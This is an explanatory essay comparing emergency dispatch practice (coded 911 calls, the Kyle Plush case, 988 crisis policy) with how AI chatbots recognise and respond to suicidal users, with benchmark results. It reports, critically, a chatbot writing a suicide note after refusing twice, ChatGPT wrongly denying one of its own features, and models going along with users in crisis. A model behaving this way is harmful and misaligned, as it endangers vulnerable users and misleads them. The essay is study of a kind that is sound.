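On November 13, 2019, a woman in Oregon, Ohio, called 911, said she would like to order a pizza, and gave her street. Anyone listening in the room could assume the address was for the delivery, but it was also what the dispatcher most needed to know.

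The dispatcher, Tim TenEyck, asked whether she had called 911 to order a pizza. She said yes and started to give her apartment number. TenEyck assumed she had the wrong number and told her so. According to the recording published by WTOL, a local broadcaster, she said no several times and told him, "you're not understanding." He replied, "I'm getting you now."

TenEyck's correction gave the caller a chance to hang up if she had dialed by mistake, but she insisted that she had the right number. In CNN's *Woman calls 911 to report domestic violence allegation*, he said that her insistence persuaded him, as did the fact that she did not sound drunk. "This code is not a code that automatically means something," he said. He had never had such a call in 14 years on the job, so he was not matching her words to a code he knew from experience.

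He then switched to yes-or-no questions. WTOL reports that he asked whether the suspect was still there and whether anyone needed medical help. Her replies included "Yup. I need a large pizza" and "No. With pepperoni." The first word of each reply answered TenEyck's question, and the rest disguised the call from anyone listening. When he asked whether she could stay on the line, she said no, and he did not press her.

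TenEyck told the officers to turn off their sirens before they arrived so the man would not hear them coming. He also told them the caller had ordered a pizza, so they knew not to give her away. They arrested her mother's boyfriend, who had allegedly punched the mother and pushed her around the house.

The local police chief said some dispatchers would have hung up, but TenEyck thought any dispatcher in the country could have handled the call. One successful call cannot show who is right, especially since a coded call that fails may be recorded as a prank or a wrong number and never reach the news. The British figures do not help either, because they count key presses rather than spoken codes.

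Simulated calls, like those in the Stockholm comparison of two protocols, could provide better evidence. Actors would phone in with disguised requests, mixed with pranks and real wrong numbers. The mixture matters because a dispatcher who treated every pizza order as a coded call for help would catch all the disguised requests but also send police to many callers who didn't need them.

### Covert signals for an AI agent

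The woman in Ohio had an advantage over someone using a text chat, because people near a caller with a phone to her ear mostly hear only her half of the conversation. Someone looking over a chat user's shoulder can read both halves and scroll back through them, so a question that may be safe by phone, such as "Is he still there?", may be dangerous in a chat.

A user in this position first needs a signal that takes almost no effort, such as a short word or a tap on an icon. The Silent Solution has three features worth copying. Callers hear the instruction to press 55 during the call, so they don't have to know it beforehand. An accidental call from a pocket is unlikely to include a 55 within seconds of that instruction. An operator also keeps listening in case the caller makes a noise instead.

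An abuser can read an on-screen prompt such as "type 55 if you are in danger", and publicity that teaches victims a standard signal teaches abusers too. A private word that the user chooses in advance avoids this, but few people will set one up before they need it, and an abuser with access to the account may find it. A developer could offer both kinds of signal, but neither will reach everyone, so an agent should never treat the absence of a signal as evidence that the user is safe.

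Follow-up questions should need only one harmless word in reply. Three yes-or-no questions can establish whether the other person is present, whether anyone is hurt and whether the user wants the police. A text agent could begin with a question like "Would it be easier if I kept this to yes-or-no questions?", which would look ordinary to someone else who read it.

Disguising the questions themselves is riskier. If the agent asks "Is anyone else there for dinner?", a user who really wants dinner will answer too. Even a user who understands the disguise may misread a question. If each question independently has a 10% chance of being misunderstood, the chance of at least one misunderstanding in three questions is about 27%. An agent should ask as few disguised questions as possible and confirm the answer that matters most.

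The agent's replies must also be safe if the wrong person reads them, including in a notification on a locked phone. The Metropolitan Police's page on silent calls has a "Leave this site" link that opens Google, and a chat app could have something similar. The agent should not be the one to bring the subject up again, because a follow-up message or a saved safety note that resurfaces later could expose the user, just as a returned phone call could. An alert to a chosen contact could also expose the user, since that contact may be the abuser.

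An agent should offer a covert signal only if using it can lead to help. Kerry Power's false belief that a silent call would bring the police was dangerous. An agent that cannot contact anyone should not let a user think that it has, even if making this clear weakens the disguise a little. Where 911 accepts texts, the agent could suggest texting the "order" to 911, which keeps the cover and tells the user where to get help.

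False alarms are a bigger problem for an agent than for a dispatcher, because asking an AI assistant for a pizza is normal, unlike asking 911 for one. If an agent treated "pizza" as a code, nearly all its alarms would be false, since so few of the people asking would be in danger. It would do better to look for what TenEyck noticed, a person who keeps going after a correction that should have ended the conversation. Similar clues would be giving an address the request doesn't require, or saying "yes" and then something that doesn't fit the question. Even then, the agent should ask a harmless question before it alerts anyone.

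A developer can test whether a language model notices coded requests for help by mixing disguised requests with ordinary ones. The disguises need to be new, because the pizza call is famous enough that a model may have learned it from its training data. Recognizing that call would not show that the model can notice a code it has never seen.

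## Instructions, handoff and sending help

Even a top-priority ambulance may be many minutes away, so the call-taker's next job is to tell the caller what to do until it arrives. Staying on the line also lets the call-taker hear changes that should raise or lower the priority, and report them to the crew. An AI agent that suspects a user is in danger has similar choices, though it often can't send anyone.

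### CPR by telephone

In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by an estimated 10% for every minute without cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), according to *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*. The call-taker therefore gets the caller to lay the patient flat, place both hands on the chest and start pushing. International guidelines leave out rescue breaths when an untrained caller is helping an adult, which also gives a frightened caller less to get wrong. *Dispatcher instructions for bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and neurologically intact survival* explains that the body behind the guidelines puts starting compressions ahead of avoiding the possible harm of delayed breaths.

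*Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival*, a systematic review, covers 14 studies of whether patients survived with their brains largely unharmed. Five of them compared dispatcher-guided CPR with no bystander CPR, adjusting for established differences between patients, and all five found significantly better odds with the dispatcher's help. Patients did better still when bystanders gave CPR without a dispatcher. This does not mean the instructions did harm, because bystanders who need none can start sooner and have probably had training. The gap between the two groups also shrank when researchers adjusted for factors such as whether anyone saw the collapse.

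Up to a third of bystanders do not give CPR even when a call-taker is telling them how, and others do it poorly. *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment* paired six untrained callers with six Spanish dispatchers and a manikin that recorded each compression. The callers reliably followed simple instructions, but only two of the six pushed deep enough and fast enough. Only half the dispatchers had stressed the right depth. Six calls are too few to prove much, but the difference makes sense because callers can see where their hands are but not how deep they are pushing.

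An agent's instructions to a distressed user should be just as simple and easy to check. "Go and sit with your sister" is something a user can do and then confirm. When Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it gave her a six-step roadmap with nested bullet points, in which the 988 crisis line was one item. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that her daughter clearly found the advice easy to ignore, probably because it had so many bullet points.

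### Kyle Plush's two calls

On April 10, 2018, 16-year-old Kyle Plush became trapped in his family's minivan in a school parking lot in Cincinnati. He could not reach his phone, so he called 911 through Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Eldridge, Boucher and Harrison, the three 911 specialists named in the city's later settlement with his family, reconstructed what followed in their 2021 *Kyle Plush Settlement Agreement Report*.

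Plush first called at 3:16 p.m. He said he was stuck, and then trapped, in a van in the parking lot of Seven Hills School. An automated greeting drowned out part of the call, and the dispatchers never heard him say he was "going to die in here", according to Fox News. The call-taker had colleagues listen to the call, and it went to dispatch at 3:22 as an "unknown trouble", with a record that described a "female stuck in a van". The dispatcher gave two officers an address estimated from the phone's signal and said the vehicle might be in the lot of a thrift store across from the school.

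At 3:34 Plush called again and said he couldn't hear the call-taker. She treated it as a silent call, muted her microphone and switched on a text system for deaf callers. She and many others in the industry did not know that the system cut the caller's volume by about 75%. While it was on, Plush said he was in a gold Honda Odyssey in the sophomore parking lot. He said twice that this was not a joke, and that he was almost dead. The center's software kept freezing, and nobody added the second call to the dispatch record.

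The officers did not get out of their car to check any van. They had the windows up and music on, and the available body camera video does not show them entering the lot where Plush was. They closed the call with the note "nothing found". About 11 minutes later, a sheriff's deputy directing traffic at the school phoned the center for more details so he could look again. He also mentioned a run-in with a woman in a van and wondered whether she had called as a joke. Plush's father eventually found his son dead in the minivan.

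A police report found that 911 operators had not shared critical information with the officers on the scene, but police would not explain exactly what went wrong (WKYC, *Exactly how did city fail Kyle Plush?*). Two independent reviews listed several mistakes without blaming any city employee, and the family called this inadequate (WVXU, *Kyle Plush's Mother Says Report Is 'Not Enough'*, 2018). In 2021 the city agreed to pay $6 million and carry out a five-year reform plan (WVXU, 2021).

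The second call should have changed the response. The caller named the vehicle and the lot, and made it clear that someone was dying. If the center had treated a second call from the same phone as an update to the first, the officers could have had these details. The case should also have stayed open after the officers found nothing, because that meant the search had failed, not that the caller was safe.

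ChatGPT's alert to a trusted contact deliberately leaves out most details, as the sample in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* shows. This protects the user's privacy, but the contact cannot tell whether to phone tomorrow or drive over now. An agent could ask the user which facts it may pass on, such as their location. It could also include a level of urgency without quoting the conversation, and ask the contact to report back after reaching the user.

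### How 988 chooses a response

988 is the US Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centers that answer calls, texts and chats. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors to ask everyone whether they have had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. A supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation. Counselors may use their own wording if it gets the same information.

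A "yes" to the first question leads to a fuller assessment of the person's desire to die, intent, capability and "buffers" (things that protect them). A "yes" to the second means the counselor must find out whether a suicide attempt is under way.

The most intrusive response, sending emergency services without the person's consent, depends on "imminent risk", meaning the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. Even then, the counselor first works with the person on a way to stay safe and chooses the least invasive step that will work. That could be a written safety plan, a visit from a relative, a mobile team of mental health workers, or a three-way call. The three-way call is a form of warm handoff, in which the first helper stays in contact until the next one has taken over. Counselors may send emergency services without consent only if these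 efforts fail and the person will not or cannot act to stay safe, or if an attempt is already in progress.

988 also requires a center that requests emergency services to confirm that they reached the person, and to record what it did if it cannot confirm this. That rule would have helped in Cincinnati. A supervisor then reviews the decision to request help, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a less invasive approach could have worked.

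Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, counted how often centers send help. This white paper comes from the organization that runs 988. Centers that reported data for fiscal years 2020 to 2023 sent emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%:

| | Dispatches | Share of dispatches |
|---|---|---|
| The person agreed | 16,779 | 43% |
| The person did not or could not agree | 16,402 | 42% |
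| Responders could not find the person; consent unclear | 5,578 | 14% |

On its website, 988 Lifeline says that over half of emergency dispatches happen with the caller's consent. In the data above, the share is over half (50.6%) only if we leave out people whom responders could not find. About one call in 120 led to a dispatch without consent, or one in 90 if all the unclear cases also lacked consent.

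In a 2007 sample from four centers, the share of calls in which a center sent help ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. A difference this large suggests that counselors applied different thresholds, though some centers may also have had more callers in acute danger.

The network wrote rules for imminent risk because counselors had been doing too little. Drapeau cites a study in which researchers listened in on calls in 2003 and 2004 and found 33 suicide attempts in progress. Centers sent emergency services to 6 of them, and in 10 cases the counselor started no rescue. In a 2012 study at eight centers, emergency services went to 76 of 99 callers with an attempt in progress. The new rules may well have caused much of this change, but the second study relied on forms the counselors filled in themselves, which could have made their performance look better.

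### Benefits and harms of sending help

The evidence that 988 as a whole saves lives is encouraging. A study of Americans aged 15 to 34, described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*, found 35,529 suicides between the July 2022 launch and December 2024, compared with 39,901 expected from earlier trends. In the ten states where answered calls rose most, the reduction was 18.2%. According to PBS, the researchers found no similar change in England and a smaller one among Americans over 65, who are less likely to use the line, but they could not be certain that 988 was the only cause. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call.

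None of this shows whether sending help *without consent* saves lives. Such dispatches happen in about 1% of calls, and the benefit could come entirely from the other 99%. Researchers could find out by comparing what later happened to similar callers at centers with high and low dispatch rates.

Police visits can cause serious harm. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025) reports that police in San Diego killed eight people in crisis between 2016 and 2022. They used less-than-lethal force on more than 1,500 others after 911 calls related to mental health. In Chicago, police fatally shot one person in crisis and used force such as tasers, batons or handcuffs on more than 150 others over four years. These figures do not give the risk of a single visit, which would also require the total number of visits. They come from 911 calls in general, not from 988 referrals.

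*National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (2024) found that when US police shot and injured someone, the injury was especially likely to be fatal if the incident was a well-being check or involved behavioral health needs. This does not show how often well-being checks lead to a shooting.

*The Problem with 988* (2024), a report by Trans Lifeline, a crisis line for trans people, draws on surveys and interviews with hotline users to call for an end to all interventions without consent. Such surveys can document harm that official statistics miss, but they cannot measure how many people survived because responders came. 988 says it must sometimes involve police to protect people at imminent risk, although contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous for some.

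Fear of a police visit may also stop people from calling. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that 988 would send law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced to go to a hospital. 988 responds that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, but that figure averages over all callers, most of whom are not at imminent risk. People at imminent risk have more reason to worry, because about one in four of the calls that counselors judged to involve such risk ended with a dispatch the person had not agreed to.

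### An agent's possible responses

Here are six responses available to an agent or its developer, from the least to the most intrusive:

| Response | What it needs | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and ask | A user who will answer | Brief annoyance |
| Give a crisis line or other resource | The user's country, so that the number works | The user may feel brushed off |
| Connect the user to a trained person | The user's consent and counselors on duty | Counselor time that someone else may need |
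| Alert a chosen contact | Consent in advance, the user's name and the contact's details | A frightened friend and a private matter exposed |
| Refer to company reviewers | Trained staff, available day and night, and clear notice to users | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Notify emergency services | Legal authority, the user's identity, an exact location and staff who can talk to the dispatcher | Possible force or forced hospital care, and a crew kept from another call |

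The order of the fourth and fifth responses is debatable, because some users would rather have a stranger read everything than have a friend learn one fact. ChatGPT's feature uses both responses.

Giving users a phone number instead of connecting them to a person leaves the hardest step to them. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher, would like a trained human to be able to join the conversation and ask what is going on. Suppose a tenth of the 1.35 million people a week in NPR's estimate accepted such an offer and talked for 20 minutes. That would take 45,000 staff hours a week, or more than 1,100 full-time counselors working without breaks. This is a large staff, but a service with 900 million users could conceivably provide it.

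Notifying emergency services is the hardest option for a company to use well. In a 2025 statement quoted by Techdirt (2025), OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats to *other* people to the police after human review, but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A company that did refer self-harm cases would have to supply the user's address itself, since a call from its office would carry the office's location. If the 911 center called back, it would reach the company and not the person in danger.

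Plush's first call suggests a better arrangement when the user wants help. Siri placed the call from his own phone, so the center received a location estimate and could hear him directly. An agent could also call from the user's phone, and it could keep a written record of what the user says to repeat if the call-taker cannot hear them. In Plush's case, that record would have included the gold Honda and the sophomore parking lot.

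Calls placed by a device also create false alarms. The Android update probably raised one British police force's silent calls by 25%. Asking the user to confirm with a tap would prevent most of these false alarms, but someone who has passed out cannot tap. A countdown that calls unless the user cancels would help that person, but it would also call 911 for everyone who had put the phone down. A countdown therefore makes sense only after strong evidence of physical danger, such as when a user says they have already hurt themselves and then stops replying.

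### ChatGPT's alerts in practice

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature works only on personal accounts, and OpenAI says it is not an emergency service or a crisis response system. Users get a notice before human reviewers read a conversation. This lets them correct a misunderstanding or reach out to the contact first, but it also warns users who want to stay hidden.

The feature can help only people who know about it, and NPR found in September 2026 that it was hard to discover. A reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a notice about it. ChatGPT also did not mention it when a producer set up a new account. When she asked about it directly, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted.

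The test seems to have used ChatGPT's voice mode, where the feature was not yet available, so typed conversations might have gone better. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature when a user who is typing shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That is a poor time to set it up, because the contact has up to a week to accept and the user may be in danger that night. Wilcox said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

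Even a well-advertised feature would miss some of the people who need it most. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others, which makes it harder for them to name a contact. Wilcox pointed out that a user can switch to an account with no contact listed, and that a friend who declines the role could add to the user's distress. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

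### Privacy and the duty to alert

Rottenberg used a prompt that was popular on Reddit to set up ChatGPT as a therapist called "Harry". According to WKBW, the prompt told the chatbot not to refer her to professionals or outside resources, and to keep everything private. ChatGPT still recommended therapy and 988, but her mother says it did not assess her risk. It also refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time. Such a request is no longer ambiguous, and 988's rules would have required a counselor to assess her immediate safety.

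Reiley argues that the chatbot did harm just by being available to confide in. She told NPR that without it, more of her daughter's distress would probably have reached her friend, her therapist or her parents, and "she might be alive today". Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the chat log for NPR, said that ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. That would have respected Rottenberg's privacy while still guiding her toward a person who could help.

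Others want the law to decide when a company must report a message. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues that US online providers have no clear rules on when a worrying message justifies a report to police, which leaves the public dependent on each company's choices. It proposes mandatory reporting, citing child protection law, which already requires providers to report as soon as "reasonably possible". The comparison is weaker for suicide risk because an image of child abuse is usually evidence of a crime in itself, while a letter "for my sister to have, just in case" may not indicate any danger. If the law punished companies for missed cases but not for false alarms, they would also have good reason to report almost everything.

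Techdirt takes the opposite side, calling OpenAI's review of conversations surveillance. It argues that liability pushes companies to monitor and report users rather than help them, and that sending police to a suicidal person can end in that person's death. It would spend the money on mental health care instead. Its argument is stronger against sending police than against alerts in general, since a message to a friend the user chose carries much less risk.

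Much of the disagreement comes down to whether alerts would stop people from confiding, and how much that would matter. Let b be the reduction in a user's risk of death from confiding in the agent, and a the further reduction from an alert. Let d be the share of users in danger who stop confiding because of the alerts. Counting only deaths, and assuming that those who stop confiding get no benefit, alerts are worthwhile when

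(1 − d)(a + b) > b

If confiding helps, so that b is above zero, this gives

d < a/(a + b)

If an alert helps as much as confiding does, the policy is worthwhile as long as fewer than half of these users go silent. If an alert helps only a quarter as much, the policy is worthwhile only if fewer than 20% do. Reiley believes that confiding in the chatbot did her daughter more harm than good, because it took the place of people who could have helped. In that case, alerts would save lives even if they drove many users away. Neither side has measured how much alerts or confiding help, or how many users would go silent.

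Asking for consent in advance could keep some people from going silent. 988's review form includes whether the counselor asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which people say, while well, how they want to be treated in a crisis. An agent could ask a similar question when someone opens an account. In focus groups held by Whiteside's organization, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. If a user who had chosen a contact later told the agent to keep everything private, the agent could weigh that request against the earlier instruction.

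## How well machines recognize distress and act on it

Some dispatch centers already use software that listens to calls and alerts staff to what it detects. Their experience helps in judging AI agents because dispatch centers separate noticing an emergency from responding to it, while a chatbot does both in a single reply.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The Danish company Corti makes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019), Blomberg and colleagues ran it on recordings of 108,607 calls in Copenhagen, 918 of them about a cardiac arrest. The software recognized 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers who took the calls, and its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 97.3% compared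 with 98.8%. Because more than 99% of the calls were not about cardiac arrest, that difference meant about 2,900 false alarms instead of 1,300.

Blomberg and colleagues then tested the software on live calls, in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (2021). The software analyzed 169,049 calls and classified 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of these.

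| | Alert shown | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the software flagged | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With the usual margin of error, the true effect could lie anywhere from about 2 points worse to 7 points better.

The earlier study made the software look much more useful than this because it compared the software with dispatchers instead of measuring how much it helped them. Dispatchers who received no alert still recognized 90.5% of the arrests the software flagged, so acting on every alert would have raised that figure by less than 10 percentage points. The alerts were also hard to trust because only one in eight was correct, and a dispatcher who could hear the patient talking had good reason to ignore one. An alert that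 came after the dispatcher already suspected an arrest would have made no difference.

### Current uses in dispatch

Corti's software now monitors every medical call to 911 in Seattle, but there it is used to advise dispatchers to send less help. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that since December 2023 the software has displayed a message on the dispatcher's screen when it classifies a call as suitable for a nurse line in Texas. The dispatcher makes the decision and faces no penalty for ignoring the message.

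A false alarm in Copenhagen took up some of a dispatcher's attention, but a wrong prompt in Seattle can delay a caller's ambulance. The city's usual response times do not apply to the nurse line, where callers may wait hours, and the city does not track those waits. In 2022, before the prompts began, a retiree named Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being sent to the line. She never got care and was later found dead at home.

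Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% with the prompts (Corti's news release had said 50%). The increase does not show that dispatchers diverted the right callers, and the fire department told Beekman it had no figures on outcomes to share. Its medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but they did not. Sayre nevertheless said the department had validated the system and the next step was to use it for more serious calls. That seems premature without outcomes for the callers already diverted.

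Other software predicts how ill a patient will turn out to be. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (2026) used 38,523 records from Nanning, China, of patients with symptoms such as chest pain or breathlessness. The researchers trained a model on records from 2021 to 2024 and tested it on those from 2025. The model checked the call-takers' notes for 300 common pairs of Chinese characters. A "critical outcome" meant that the patient died at the scene, stayed unstable despite treatment or got worse quickly.

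Adding call-takers' notes to basic facts such as age and sex raised the model's score on the ROC measure from 0.68 to 0.81, so the notes evidently contained useful clues that the basic facts did not capture. Quebec's priorities scored 0.70 on the same measure, but the comparison is loose because the Nanning study covers only some complaints. Among the tenth of patients whom the model ranked highest, 78% had a critical outcome, compared with 24% overall.

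The model's probabilities are less convincing than its ranking. The study calls them acceptable because of a Brier score of 0.188, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and predicting 24.2% for every patient would have scored 0.183. One likely reason for the poor score is that critical outcomes fell from 35.3% of the training cases to 24.2% of the test cases. A center could use the ranking to decide whom to look at first, but it would have to correct the probabilities before comparing them with a threshold for sending an ambulance. The study also used old records, so no dispatcher saw a prediction, and Copenhagen's experience suggests that a live trial could produce quite different results.

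### How DistressBench scores a reply

A chat model has no dispatcher to act on its alerts, so its reply has to both recognize distress and respond to it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this. It tested 25 models on 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the user's messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The model writes every reply, but only its last one is scored.

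Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted the checklists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more. A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

Here is an invented checklist for the user who wants a letter "for my sister to have, just in case":

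| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the letter may be a sign of danger | 20 | Yes |
| Gives the 988 crisis line | 15 | No |
| Suggests one way to get through tonight | 10 | Yes |
| Does not lecture | 5 | Yes |

The score is

(20 + 10 + 5) / (20 + 15 + 10 + 5) = 70%

That is close to the median model's score of 71.4%, even though the user never gets the number. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Clinicians' replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist, and they revised most of their replies from a model's drafts. Their score shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria, but not how well a clinician would do without the checklist.

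Here is how models did on each kind of criterion:

| | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lecturing or shaming | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizes the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offers steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Says it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

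Models do best where they only have to avoid doing something wrong. The last row, on disclaimers, matters least. Disclaimers carry only about 5% of the weight, and they appear throughout the checklists mainly because the drafting prompt specified them.

Three AI models graded the replies by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, they agreed with the clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. A second panel of three different models ranked the same top five models in the same order, so the results do not depend much on the choice of graders.

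### Inside the 35.3% gap

The recognition-action gap is the share of cases in which a model recognizes distress but does not point the person to help. Rein and colleagues measure a broader version. Of the 36,337 replies that met every criterion for recognizing distress, 12,824 (35.3%) missed at least one criterion for resources. Across models, the gap ranged from 15.9% for Muse Spark 1.2 to 69.6%.

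Missing one criterion is very different from offering nothing. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the gap conversations at random:

| What the model offered | Share of gap conversations |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help, in the last reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, in the last reply | 58.5% |
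| No route suited to the danger | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

The last two rows come to about 2.8% and 1.9% of all recognized cases. So the usual failure in the 35.3% is an incomplete or generic answer, such as advice to "talk to someone" when the user needed a particular service. In about a fifth of the longer gap conversations, the model had mentioned a route earlier but left it out of the last reply. Whether that is a failure is debatable. The user can scroll up, but someone in crisis may not, and a call-taker would repeat the instruction.

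The researchers also showed 22 of the models their own failed replies, each beside a reply that met the missing criterion. They first had the model choose the better message without the checklist, then gave it the criterion and had it choose the reply that met it. For 85% of the failures, by weight, the models could identify the reply that met the criterion but had not preferred it. For 4%, they could not tell the two apart. In 39% of the cases about resources, the model defended leaving them out in its explanation.

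This suggests that many omissions occur because models and clinicians differ on what the user needs, though the clinicians' style may explain part of the result. Models preferred the alternative in 10% of comparisons when clinicians had prepared it, and in 34% when another model had written it. The test does not show who was right about any particular user, but a developer who wants models to meet the clinicians' standard will probably have to state it rather than wait for a more capable model to meet it without being told.

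Replies that are too long can also score well. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length dropped it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a reply needs extra words to name a service and plan for the night. Still, a checklist would give credit for the crisis line in the roadmap that ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg, which her mother thought was easy to ignore. Length does not explain the gap, which was 36.5% among the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% among the longest quarter.

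### Longer and real conversations

DistressBench is a written test, so it cannot show whether anyone calls a crisis line. Because the user's messages are fixed in advance, it also cannot show how a user reacts to a clumsy question. Every conversation in it involves distress, so it provides little evidence about false alarms among ordinary users. A model that gave everyone a crisis line would do well on the resource criteria, even though it would annoy many people who didn't need one.

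It is unclear whether clinicians would prefer to send the higher-scoring replies. The replies they were willing to send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for those they were unwilling to send. However, their agreement on which replies to send was barely better than chance.

Three messages are also too few to show what happens as distress builds. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 clinicians and trainees play fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one at a time. They rated 829 replies from one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b.

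Nearly all of the model's replies expressed empathy, but only 41% named a specific resource and 14% invited the user to keep talking. The first reply acknowledged the risk 85% of the time for past self-injury but 27% of the time for past suicidal thoughts. Acknowledgments became more common as the disclosures added up, while invitations to keep talking became rarer and, by the seventh message, were about a sixth as likely as at the start.

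The model therefore recognized more distress but engaged less with the person, whereas a call-taker would stay on the line as the danger became clearer. These results come from one older model, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but developers can test any model for the same pattern.

DistressBench includes 20 much longer conversations, about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately tried to make one model fail. They recorded at least one serious failure in 18 of them, most often the model going along with the user in a crisis. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, these results cannot show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

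Real calls are a harder test of recognition. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Operators had filled in a standard questionnaire, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, during each call. The researchers counted a caller as high-risk if the answers showed suicidal thoughts with a method, intent or plan.

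Without extra training, a large model specialized in Arabic found none of the 18 high-risk calls in a test set of 60. After training on 237 calls, it found 12. A general model working from English translations found 16, but the test set is too small for a difference of four to mean much. The models did worse on the milder category, which covers a wish to be dead or suicidal thoughts without a method.

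Even these calls may make recognition look easier than it is for an agent. A trained operator was working through the questionnaire, so the transcripts probably contain direct questions about suicide and the caller's answers. An agent has to decide for itself whether to ask those questions.

### A three-level protocol

Dispatch protocols separate deciding how urgent a case is from deciding what to do about it. An October 2026 experiment came close to testing that idea in language models. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, worked with clinicians to write a protocol with three levels:

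| Level | When a model should choose it | What the reply should do |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Suicidal thoughts, a plan, intent or a past attempt; or feeling like a burden, feeling alone and having less fear of death, all together | State the concern, give 911 and 988, urge the user to reach someone who can be there in person, and ask whether they are safe now |
| Elevated | Hopelessness, or two of those three feelings | Respond to the feelings, ask about suicidal thoughts, mention 988, encourage contact with someone, and perhaps offer a coping step |
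| Standard | Anything else | Help with the request, and raise suicide only if the message calls for it |

A crisis reply had to stay under about 150 words and leave out general advice. At every level, the model was not allowed to claim it had contacted anyone. That rule guards against the kind of false belief Kerry Power had about silent calls.

Eight models replied to three sets of social media posts: 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection on self-harm, and 243 from X. Each model worked under four conditions:

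- **Baseline:** an instruction to be kind, clear and helpful.
- **Labels only:** a list of warning signs found in the post, with no protocol.
- **Own level:** the protocol, with the model silently choosing the level.
- **Supplied level:** the protocol, with the level worked out from the labels.

Another model then checked every reply for 29 possible problems, such as missing a sign of suicide risk or giving a wrong resource. The table shows the share of replies with at least one problem, averaged over the eight models:

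| | Baseline | Labels only | Own level | Supplied level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 44% | 51% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Self-harm collection | 32% | 33% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| X | 19% | 21% | 5.3% | 3.4% |

Labels alone did not make replies safer overall. On the Reddit posts, they significantly increased the share of problem replies in four models and reduced it in none. On the X posts, Gemma-3-27B missed signs of distress in 6% of its replies when it had the labels, down from 12%, but it gave wrong information in 63%, up from 14%. These errors included unsuitable resources and unwarranted advice to escalate.

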